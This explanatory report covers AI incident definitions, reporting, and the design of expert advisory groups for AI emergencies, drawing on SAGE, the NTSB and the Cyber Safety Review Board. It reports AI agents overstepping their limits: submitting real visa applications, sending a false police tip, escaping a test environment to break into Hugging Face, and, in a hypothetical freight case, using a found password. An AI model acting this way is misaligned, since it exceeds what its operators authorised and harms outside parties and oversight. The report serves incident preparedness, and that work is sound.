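# Expert advisory groups in AI incidents and information sharing between competing developers

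## What counts as an AI incident and who takes part in the response

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, comes close to causing it, or acts outside what its operator authorised. Many of the incidents of 2026 involved frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When one of these systems fails, people have to establish what happened, stop it, repair the damage and warn anyone else who may face the same danger. Usually no single organisation has all the evidence needed to do this. Two practices are meant to address this problem. Groups of experts from several organisations interpret the evidence, and competing companies exchange safety knowledge.

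### Accidents, misuse and unauthorised actions

An accident is unintended harm from ordinary use of a system. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, mentions teenage suicide cases that implicate companion chatbots, which had drawn vulnerable children into harmful exchanges. In misuse, the system works as designed, but a person uses it to cause harm. The report's example is the state-sponsored attackers who began using AI tools for cyber espionage in late 2025.

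Unauthorised action requires an AI agent, a system that can do things (submit a form, run code, send a message) as well as produce text. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

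The most careful official definition of such behaviour is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys a command that a stranger hid in a web page (a "prompt injection"), the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the developer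 or involve hacking. An agent that makes a payment or moves physical machinery without permission would also qualify.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to.

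In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies' definition excludes prompt injection. He calls this a blind spot for the affected companies, which do suffer the same loss whether or not an attacker steered the agent. His firm sells security services, but that doesn't make his point wrong. The agencies' narrower definition is suited to a different purpose, finding out why agents overstep their limits when nobody asks them to.

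An incident can also have more than one kind of cause. In some of Anthropic's incidents, according to the same column, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Those incidents involved both a human mistake and an agent's actions. On the first day of a response, people may not know which mattered more, or whether an attacker was involved, so a definition based on cause is a poor guide to whom to call. The broad definition at the start of this section avoids that problem, but it covers very different events.

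### One event under several definitions

Most definitions in use are narrower, and they differ. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and uses "hazard" for potential harm. The twenty unprocessed visa applications look like a hazard at most. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more strictly, as death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The applications don't meet that definition either.

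California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models, has its own term, "critical safety incident". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists what the term covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, with death or bodily injury as the result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
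- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it

As publicly described, the visa case fits none of these. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts any "alleged harm or near-harm event", would probably include it. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a federal control incident, and he seems right, going by the wording.

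Counts of AI incidents vary widely, probably because counters differ on what qualifies as one. The TechRadar column counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author's own tally is more than 80. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account that puts the number in the tens of thousands. Without a shared threshold, these figures cannot show whether the problem is getting worse.

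Near-misses are the hardest events to classify. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A reporting scheme that excludes near-misses loses early warnings, but requiring a formal report on each may produce more reports than its readers can handle. The Future Society's participants encountered this trade-off, and many supported compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for the rest.

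### Sharing, reporting and response

That split only works if people keep the channels separate. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) is the clearest attempt to do so. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that runs a voluntary information-sharing agreement among its members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

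| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, usually ahead of any particular event | After a defined event, within a set period | In real time, once somebody has identified the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
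| Participants | Developers, researchers, governments | The company that reports; regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams, affected parties and, where needed, outside specialists |

In incident response, incident reporting and information sharing, the same facts go to different people, at different speeds and in different detail. In the visa case, incident response would mean halting the test, closing the route to the live website and sorting out the stray applications with the State Department. Incident reporting would mean formally notifying a government authority. Information sharing would mean Anthropic telling its rivals that an agent may look for the real form when the practice one breaks, so that they could check their own tests.

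California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

The Forum describes several ways in which confusion does damage. If anything a company says in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, its lawyers will tell its engineers to say less there, and the forum will lose the early, half-understood warnings that justified it. If a rule requires companies to report the root cause of an incident within days, they will guess, because finding the cause takes longer than that. Reports also don't contain an incident unless someone has the staff and authority to act on them, so a legislature that only requires reports may wrongly believe it has dealt with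 the problem. The Future Society's participants thought that this last weakness already exists inside companies, many of which have response plans they have never tested.

The Frontier Model Forum's members would have to file the reports, so narrow reporting duties suit them. In slides for a government workshop that same month, the Forum also said that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its argument about lawyers and candour is still plausible, and The Future Society, which favours much stronger legal duties, accepts that punitive rules discourage disclosure. The two disagree about how far to trust voluntary systems. The Future Society's participants warned that purely voluntary ones tend to miss serious harms because firms fear for their reputation and legal position.

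### Who sees what

The developer has the most detailed evidence. It has the model, its training history, the instructions it received and, if the logging worked, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. The developer can also stop the agent, revoke its passwords and permissions, and retrain the model. But it has a much harder time seeing the agent's effects on people and organizations outside the company. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and the tip went undetected for 72 days, according to the TechRadar column.

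The victim of an AI incident has records that the agent did not write, such as log-ins, requests to the website and changes to files. The TechRadar column advises companies to keep these records out of an agent's reach and to treat the agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. A victim can fix the vulnerability, work out what it has lost and go to court. But it may not know that an AI system was responsible until the developer tells it, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. If the victim is also the AI company's customer, their contract may not mention any right to cooperation in a forensic investigation, according to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026).

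Often another company has built the developer's model into its own product. That company can see how people use the product but knows less about the model than the developer does. The Future Society notes that confidentiality clauses typically stop each company from looking at the other's data, so each can plausibly say that the fault began elsewhere.

The cloud host rents out the computers on which the model or the victim's systems run. It is well placed to see activity on those machines and can cut them off, but interpreting a model's behaviour is harder. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of a May 2026 workshop, that responders may have to choose between stopping an agent mid-task, going back to an earlier version of the model, and isolating a data store on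 which other systems depend. He adds that recovery requires the engineers who know the model's history, and they may never have taken part in an incident response. Saul's team helps with events on the customer's side of the "shared responsibility model", the usual division of security duties between a host and its customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud computing and also develop AI models, so a developer's host can be its competitor.

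Rival developers have none of the incident's records, but only they can test whether their unreleased models do the same thing, and they can fix those models before anyone gets hurt.

Governments can compel companies to act where a law gives them the power, and they can compare reports from companies that do not talk to each other. However, The Future Society observes that state-backed AI safety institutes have the technical expertise but no enforcement powers, and that the regulators with those powers lack the expertise. The United States is still working out its arrangements. In October 2026, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that it then put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

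Outside investigators are organisations independent of the developer that examine an incident with some access to the developer's internal evidence. They can compare the developer's account with the victim's and publish a judgement that neither controls, but they depend on others for access to evidence and on hearing about the event at all. *How Can A Board Become Aware Of Incidents?*, from the report of a 2021 workshop on investigating cyber incidents, points out that most such incidents, unlike air accidents, leave no crash site. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers the same May workshop that Saul addressed, reports that an AI system may also behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the event. Evidence the developer didn't record at the time may therefore be permanently lost.

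Nobody has settled how these parties should divide the work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about the workshop's findings, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

### Two problems

The party with the best evidence about an incident usually has the most to lose if that evidence is read unfavourably. Hoefer writes that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need these details, and so do plaintiffs and prosecutors. Developers do not always hide incidents. Anthropic, for example, reported the visa applications to the government itself. But even in such a case, the developer decides what to look for and how to describe it, and outsiders have little to check the description against.

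The other difficulty is that a fault one developer finds may also exist in its rivals' models. Dempsey notes that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, there were reports of similar behaviour by other frontier developers' products. These reports are suggestive but not conclusive, because everyone was looking harder after July and similar behaviour can have different causes. But a rival cannot rule out a common cause without details from the company that had the incident first, and that company has commercial and legal reasons to withhold them.

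A technical advisory group brings together experts from several organisations to interpret evidence for the people who must decide how to respond. The group makes no decisions itself. How well it works depends largely on whether it is permanent or formed for a single event, and on what legal authority it has. A group without authority can ask a developer for its logs, but the developer can refuse.

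Two legal concepts, trade secrets and competitively sensitive information, limit what such a group may see and what rivals may tell each other. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The training method behind a faulty model could be one. Competitively sensitive information is information that would help rivals align their conduct, such as prices, costs, capacity or release plans. Disclosing a trade secret mainly hurts its owner, but an exchange of sensitive information between competitors is likely to hurt their customers, so the owner's consent does not make the exchange safe. A developer that tells its rivals how an agent got out of a test is passing on a safety warning. If it adds that it will hold back its next model until the spring, it is also sharing competitively sensitive information.

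## How an expert group is called in and gives advice during an emergency

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has given British ministers technical advice during national emergencies since 2009, and officials have documented in detail how it works. It has advised on swine flu, the 2010 volcanic ash cloud, the Fukushima nuclear accident, the 2018 Salisbury attack and Covid-19. None of these emergencies involved AI, but ministers had to act quickly on evidence they could not interpret themselves, and they would face much the same problem after a serious AI incident.

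The government assembles a new SAGE for each emergency, partly from lists of experts that civil servants keep in advance, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*.

### Who activates the group

The UK Government's *The Amber Book* (2025), a crisis manual for central government, divides emergency response into three tiers. Local services such as the fire brigade and councils handle most emergencies. If a problem is too big for them, the government department responsible for that kind of risk takes the lead. For the most serious emergencies, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, to agree a collective response. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to convene COBR, on the Cabinet Office's advice. The manual's thresholds are only indicative, and include nationwide consequences, effects that spread from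 one sector to another, and a rare event that differs substantially from what departments planned for. A new kind of AI incident might well meet the rare-event threshold before the others.

Under the UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR can activate SAGE, and it does so mainly when ministers from several departments need coordinated scientific advice about a particular emergency. Officials should consider whether they need SAGE when COBR first meets, and keep the question under review. However, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser can call a "precautionary SAGE" for a risk that is escalating or imminent but has not yet required COBR. This provision would probably matter more for AI than for floods, since experts may recognise the danger in a model's behaviour well before the model does visible damage.

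Once COBR has activated SAGE, civil servants form a secretariat, by default in the Government Office for Science. They find the experts, arrange the meetings (which may be online) and keep the minutes. If the responsible department planned for this kind of emergency, the secretariat starts from the department's list of names, but if nobody foresaw it, the secretariat has to draw up the list during the emergency.

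### From a question to an agreed statement

COBR commissions the advice, and the secretariat keeps the group's work focused on the decisions that ministers face. Under the guidance, SAGE should expect to explain what is happening, how the situation might develop, how likely each scenario is and how to monitor the situation better. Ministers may also want to know which technical measures could reduce the harm, what they would cost, and the technical pros and cons of an option somebody else has proposed.

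The guidance sets no standard form for questions to experts, and with AI the wording would matter a great deal. Experts can't usefully answer "Is this model safe?" at short notice, but they can at least work on "If customers keep using it until tomorrow evening, how likely is another break-in?", and an official can act on the answer.

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs SAGE. SAGE can analyse existing data, check existing research or, if the relevant department approves the money, commission new research. It hands self-contained pieces of work to subgroups, each with its own chair. At least one member of each subgroup attends the relevant SAGE meetings, reports on progress and takes new requests back. The main committee then reviews the subgroups' findings as far as time allows.

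A subgroup can be an existing body with its own staff and working methods. During Covid-19, a permanent group of disease modellers attached to the health department joined SAGE and, according to the Institute for Government, supplied regular consensus statements on the spread of the virus. An AI security institute (a government body that tests advanced models) could join an emergency group in the same way, bringing test equipment and people who already know how to use it.

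When evidence is secret, SAGE members with high-level security clearance see it first and agree with the intelligence staff on what they can pass to the other experts. The government designed this arrangement for state secrets, but it would also suit a developer's trade secrets. A few people could examine the model itself while the rest of the group worked from their findings.

SAGE's advice does not have to be unanimous, but it should state whether all, most, some or few of the experts agree, where they differ and why. It should also state how uncertain they are and why. The secretariat collects this advice into a situation report, usually with new information in red. Once the chair has signed it off, the report goes to the COBR staff who maintain a single account of the emergency for all decision-makers. SAGE can also write papers that compare options or describe plausible scenarios, as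 it did for the ash cloud and swine flu.

The Chief Scientific Adviser usually speaks for the group at ministerial meetings. Under the UK Government's SAGE guidance, the adviser must be able to explain the full range of views, including those from other specialities. This is demanding but necessary, because a finding may go from a subgroup to the committee, then into a situation report and a short briefing. It gets shorter at each step, and a busy editor can easily cut the sentence that explains how weak the evidence is.

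Another team in COBR combines the science with legal, logistical and intelligence advice before ministers choose what to do.

SAGE normally stands down when the emergency no longer needs decisions across several departments. If the end is unclear, the members stop meeting but stay on alert. The secretariat and chair hand unfinished work to whoever still needs the advice, and an evaluation then identifies lessons and who must act on them. The UK Government's Amber Book calls an emergency that stabilises and then flares up again a "rolling crisis". This sometimes happens because nobody has dealt with the root cause. AI incidents could easily follow this pattern, because a developer can stop one agent without removing the fault from the model that runs it.

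### What people have proposed for AI

Britain already has a system for getting expert advice in an emergency, but it is less clear what would trigger it for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) explained that the National Risk Register refers to AI as a "chronic" risk, the category for medium- and long-term challenges. The science department's own AI risk register does include scenarios in which people lose control of a system. China more explicitly treats AI incidents as emergencies. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

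*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, is the broadest of three relevant proposals. It covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system. The researchers found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to such a case, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and detection criteria, and developers to write and practise escalation procedures. They also think governments should consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

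None of the recommendations in the report's published summary makes anyone responsible for convening experts. Developers, AI security institutes and government departments should coordinate better, but someone still has to call the experts in. Compulsory reporting would give officials some of the evidence, but experts investigating an incident would also need access to the logs and the model.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, focused on that missing power in a September 2025 report. According to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of the report, the Centre thinks the government lacks the legal means to intervene in an AI crisis and relies on voluntary commitments that are "imperfect and fragile". The Centre wants a law that would let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct what the companies do and, if necessary, restrict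 access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

Under this plan the government would call in the experts, presumably through COBR and SAGE, and could compel a developer to hand over what they need, which makes it the strongest of the three plans on evidence. Its weakness is that some of the relevant companies and computers are abroad. TIME suggested that other places with limited jurisdiction could also adopt the model, but an emergency order is less useful when the government has less power over the company. Parliament would also have to grant the powers first. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, its framework law for emergencies, which might offer another route to these powers.

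*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes building the emergency response around AI security institutes. These institutes now mostly do research and testing. Under the proposal, they would have a formal role in crises, with the money and political standing to carry it out. Governments would prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then request data rapidly on reasonable grounds, temporarily restrict a system's operation and open channels to other countries. Courts and public scrutiny would limit how they used these powers.

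The institute would be the natural body to call the experts, and it would often know some of them already. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the institutes have agreements with frontier developers that give them access other public bodies lack. Their legal powers are less clear, because a power to "request" data might or might not be binding, depending on how legislators write it. A crisis mandate could also bring an institute into conflict with existing agencies. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre leads on cyber defence and has its own severity scale. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network would look like a cyberattack at first, so the Centre might have the case before the AI institute heard of it.

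The think tank CNAS (2025) found similar gaps in the United States' preparations. It said the administration's AI plan did not specify who would have authority to do what, and called for the federal government to build the capacity to contain AI incidents.

### A hypothetical case over 72 hours

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent for office work, which several hospitals use to schedule appointments. The developer is also testing some of these agents on rented computers. Early one morning, a freight company discovers that somebody has logged in to its booking system with a contractor's password. Its security staff trace the connection to the rented computers and phone the developer, which confirms that one of its test agents is responsible, and the response is timed from that call.

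An incident of this size would probably not reach COBR. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 of the 429 cyber incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant. Ministers could hardly meet for each one. This example instead makes the generous assumptions that the government has put its AI security institute in charge of calling in experts and that the developer has agreed in advance to give them access. The timetable partly follows *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a forum post that its author presents as an early-stage proposal.

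By hour 6, five experts have joined a video call. Officials ask whether the agent is still active and whether anybody told it to do this. The group has high confidence that the developer's agent made the log-ins, because the two companies' records match. The group cannot say whether other agents are doing the same thing. The developer's monitoring shows none, but that monitoring also missed the first agent. The experts have no view yet on whether somebody directed the agent.

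The experts' most useful advice at this point is to save the exact version of the model, its instructions and the logs from both sides. Xiyue also wants responders to secure the evidence before anyone settles on an explanation. The developer decides whether to halt its other test agents. The freight company decides whether to take its booking system offline, which would leave lorries idle. Officials decide whether to treat the event as an emergency.

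By hour 24, the group has read the agent's log, which is missing two hours that the developer failed to record. The developer had asked the agent to reconcile some delivery records. The agent found the contractor's password in a public file and used it. Officials ask whether an outsider planted an instruction, and whether the agent reached anyone else. The experts see no sign of a planted instruction, but they have only moderate confidence that there was none because of the gap in the log. They have high confidence that the agent tried the same password at a second freight company, because the log shows the attempt.

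By now the developer has its own account of events, but Xiyue argues that the developer should not certify that account as final, and that an independent evaluator needs secure access to the evidence and enough expertise to challenge the developer's reading of it. Officials must decide whether to warn the second company immediately and whether to alert rival developers. Waiting another day would give everyone a better explanation, but any similar agent could keep operating in the meantime.

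By hour 48, the experts have rebuilt the task on isolated machines and run the saved model 40 times. In six of those runs, the model used a password that nobody had given it. Officials ask whether this will happen again and whether the hospitals should stop using the agent. The group is highly confident that the first event was not a fluke, but much less confident in any estimate of how often it would recur. The rate in the test was 15%, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 29%. A hospital's system also differs from the test.

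Most of the experts think the hospitals' version has the same fault. One disagrees, because that version has fewer permissions. Nobody can say whether rival models have the fault until their developers run the same test. Switching the agent off would remove the risk of another break-in at the hospitals but would delay appointments. The experts can help estimate both effects. Officials decide whether to switch it off if the law gives them the power; otherwise, the developer and the hospitals decide.

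By hour 72, journalists have the story. Officials ask whether the incident is over and what they can tell the public. The group has high confidence that the agent has had no access to either freight company since the first morning, because the logs at both companies match the developer's. It has moderate confidence that the agent reached nobody else. It has low confidence about the cause. Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any available means, or the instructions may have been too loose, and it could take weeks to tell these apart.

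Officials decide what to publish. Xiyue suggests telling the public whether the developer has paused access, who is conducting the review and when to expect the next update, while restricting details that would help someone repeat the break-in. Officials also decide whether the group stands down or stays on alert. The developer decides when to restart its tests, unless officials have the power to stop it.

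### Can experts diagnose while officials decide?

Xiyue describes the division of labour as "Experts diagnose, officials decide", and the UK's SAGE guidance follows the same principle. Evidence should inform a decision without dictating it, and no decision should be based on a single strand of advice. The case for this is strongest at hour 48. Nobody can tell from a 15% failure rate in a test how many delayed hospital appointments are worth accepting to prevent a break-in. That depends on law, money and what the public will tolerate, and whoever makes the choice should be answerable for it. The rule also helps the experts, who can report an unwelcome finding without having to defend the shutdown that may follow.

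But advising and deciding overlap. Given the same test results, officials will probably switch the agent off if the experts call another break-in "likely", but may wait if they call it "possible". The experts' choice of word depends partly on how bad they think each kind of mistake would be. They also influence the decision when they choose which options to put in a paper. SAGE's practice of stating the level of agreement and the reasons for uncertainty makes this influence easier to see but doesn't remove it.

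The rule also depends on officials having the power to decide. If the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is right about the gap in British law, ministers could receive excellent advice to suspend a model and only be able to ask its developer to do so. The developer would then make the decision, and the advisory group would in effect be advising a company that did not commission the advice and may not welcome it.

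A developer decides within minutes how to contain a dangerous fault, and that decision can determine what experts are able to diagnose two days later. The developer has good reason to fix the fault at once, and its customers would want it to. But if its engineers had retrained the model at hour 3 and kept no copy of the original, the experts at hour 48 would have tested a different system. Withdrawing the model also prevents testing if outside experts lose access along with everyone else.

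The best way to preserve evidence is an agreement, made before any emergency, that requires the developer to save a working copy of the agent before changing anything. The copy has to include the agent's instructions, the tools it could use and the data it could see, because the model alone may not reproduce what happened. Saving the copy need not delay the repair, but if responders have to choose, they should stop the harm first and accept weaker evidence.

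The shortage of experts is harder to fix. For a pandemic, SAGE could draw on epidemiologists from many universities, but the people who know how a particular frontier model behaves, and why, mostly work for the company that trained it. If the model is unreleased, there may be nobody else. An advisory group then relies for part of its diagnosis on a company with an interest in the result. Giving an AI security institute advance access would help, since its staff could get to know the model before anything went wrong, though they would still know it less well than its developer. An institute that tested the model and missed the fault would also have a reputation to protect, so the group should include somebody who took no part in those tests.

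Speed is the most serious problem, because an AI agent can try thousands of passwords before a secretariat has contacted the experts. Even in ordinary emergencies, the UK Government expects local scientific advice to start before the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) does, partly because it takes time to assemble experts. For chemical, biological and radiological contamination, the UK has a separate arrangement that gives immediate joint advice until a larger group is ready. AI incidents need something similar, such as a small duty team that can read a log at any hour.

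Wilkinson and colleagues propose international rapid-response teams of technical experts with both advisory and operational roles. This would be faster, but the people who diagnose the problem would no longer be separate from those who decide what to do about it. A team that has shut down a system will find it harder to report a day later that the shutdown was unnecessary.

Making some decisions before the incident also saves time. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of "if-then" plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. A company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit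 a bond. In the freight case, a plan might require the developer to suspend every agent with the same permissions within an hour of confirming that one had entered an outsider's system. Officials would have weighed the consequences of that suspension months earlier, so the experts would only have to confirm that the condition applied.

This keeps the rule intact by moving the decision to a calmer time. It seems the most promising of the replies, but it depends on good triggers. Mengesha acknowledges that false alarms would create pressure to relax the standards and that missed alarms would let harm build up. Companies may also resist precise commitments, because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Somani and colleagues found no agreed thresholds for an emergency response, so the first set would involve much guesswork. They also warn that containment may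 fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices, and a prompt decision would then help little.

Exercises are the easiest way to find out whether these arrangements work. Mengesha argues that without preparation, the people involved may have the critical conversations for the first time during the crisis. RAND runs "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises, in which participants play the senior US national security committee and recommend a response to an acute AI crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues also favour exercises, based on interviews and published work. That evidence is reasonable support, but it does not include a measured comparison between teams that practised and teams that did not.

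An exercise for senior officials mostly tests the part of the rule that covers decisions. Testing the part that covers diagnosis would take a different drill, in which someone phones a developer without warning and asks for the saved model, the complete log and an engineer who can explain them, all within six hours.

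## Who sits on the group and what authority it has

After the developer's own engineers, the people best able to explain why a frontier model failed usually work for rival companies. They have built similar systems, so they can judge, for example, whether two hours of missing logs is due to bad luck or carelessness. Engineers on both sides have a large stake in the outcome, and many own shares in their employer. The developer wants a finding that clears it. A rival's interest is less predictable. A harsh finding might win it customers, but if its own models have the same fault, it may prefer a mild finding that keeps regulators away.

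Excluding all these people doesn't guarantee a disinterested group either. Some academics depend on developers for research money or computing time, former employees may still hold shares, and consultants want future contracts. So a technical advisory group needs rules about who appoints its members, which interests disqualify them, when a member must stand aside from a case (recusal), and how the group gets its evidence. Four bodies, one of them now defunct, have handled these questions very differently.

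| | Appointment | Conflicts and recusal | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | The president nominates the Board and the Senate confirms it; the lead investigator chooses which companies help | Companies help to find facts but take no part in the analysis | Legal power to demand it |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board (2022–2025) | The homeland security secretary chose the private members | Members stood aside case by case | Voluntary cooperation |
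| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Members must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests | Through the Commission, which can fine a company that refuses |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | The president | Ordinary federal ethics law | Talks with developers; some members' agencies can compel evidence |

### Manufacturers as fact-finders

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. After an airliner crashes, the board's lead investigator invites organisations that had staff or products involved and can supply technical specialists. These "parties" typically include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. Only the federal aviation regulator has a right to take part.

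The parties' specialists join working groups on subjects such as the engines or the maintenance records, each chaired by an employee of the Board. They examine the wreckage and check the group's factual notes for mistakes, but have little role after that. The Board's own staff analyse the facts, and its members (five, at full strength) vote on the probable cause. A party can submit a written argument about what the Board should conclude, but it doesn't take part in the staff's analysis.

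Nobody expects an engine maker to be neutral about its engine, so this system makes little use of recusal. Instead, the Board limits what a party can do with its position. Lawyers, insurers and anyone acting for claimants can't represent a party. Each representative signs a statement that they are there to help the investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit. A party can share information within its own company to fix a safety problem, but needs the Board's permission to release it publicly.

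The Board enforces these rules. In 2011 it removed American Airlines from an investigation because the airline's technicians had downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing it over. In 2018 it removed Tesla, which had published its own account of a fatal crash (Tesla said it had already withdrawn). Boeing gave journalists unreleased details about the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, along with its own view of the cause. The Board let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to the investigation's information.

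Expulsion from an investigation hurts manufacturers because they want to learn quickly what failed. The threat would work less well on an AI developer. The Board can take possession of wreckage and recorders, but the equivalent evidence about an AI model is on the developer's computers, so expelling the developer might damage the investigation more than the company. An AI version would therefore need the Board's power to issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. It would also help to copy the law that keeps the Board's reports, including its findings on cause, out of civil suits for damages.

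A RAND study from the late 1990s warned that the party system could be unreliable in complex accidents, because the parties are often defendants in lawsuits over the same crash. It recommended that the Board use independent specialists more. Parties can also influence the result during fact-finding, even if they take no part in the analysis, for example when a developer's engineers suggest which 40 tests to run on a saved model. The system puts victims at a disadvantage because it excludes people who are suing the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer takes part in the investigation.

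The system also doesn't bring in competitors. Airbus has no part in a Boeing investigation unless its own staff or products were involved. This matters less in aviation, because the regulator can order every airline to inspect a suspect component. In AI, only rival developers can test their own unreleased models for the same fault, so the system would leave out people the investigation needs.

### Executives in judgement on a competitor

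The Cyber Safety Review Board included members from competing companies. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, using the National Transportation Safety Board as the model, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. It initially had 15 members, with Robert Silvers, the department's under secretary for policy, as chair and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, as his deputy. Other members came from agencies such as the National Security Agency and the FBI, and from companies including Microsoft, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks.

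Unlike an aircraft maker, these executives took part in the analysis and recommendations. Members with a conflict of interest in a review were supposed to recuse themselves from it.

The Board's hardest test was its review of Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge log-ins and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. In its April 2024 report, the Board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft admitted the inaccuracy to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

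This is good evidence that a mixed group can criticise a powerful company, even one whose products the government relies on. Adkins stood aside because Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, became acting deputy chair. The case is weaker evidence that recusal works, because it is only one example and outsiders couldn't watch the discussions.

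Her recusal protected the report's credibility but left the Board without a member who knew how a comparable company protects its keys. The Board made up for this by questioning Google, Amazon and Oracle about their own practices and comparing Microsoft's with theirs. The rivals supplied a benchmark but did not judge Microsoft. An AI group could use rivals in the same way, and would probably have to. There are only a few frontier developers, so if a fault might be common to all of them, every member who works for one has a conflict of interest, and recusal would remove about half the group.

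The Board had no subpoena power, and its members also had other jobs. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the Board in law and give it a limited power to compel evidence, but Congress didn't do so. The Board's independence in choosing cases was also doubtful. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, but it instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. It never produced a review of SolarWinds, in which the hackers had exploited weaknesses in products from Microsoft and other companies.

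In January 2025, days after President Trump began his second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. This stopped the Board's review of how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks. A memo was enough to end the review because the Board existed under an executive order. The accident board is established by statute and its members serve fixed five-year terms, which gives it more protection, but not complete protection. In May 2025 Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

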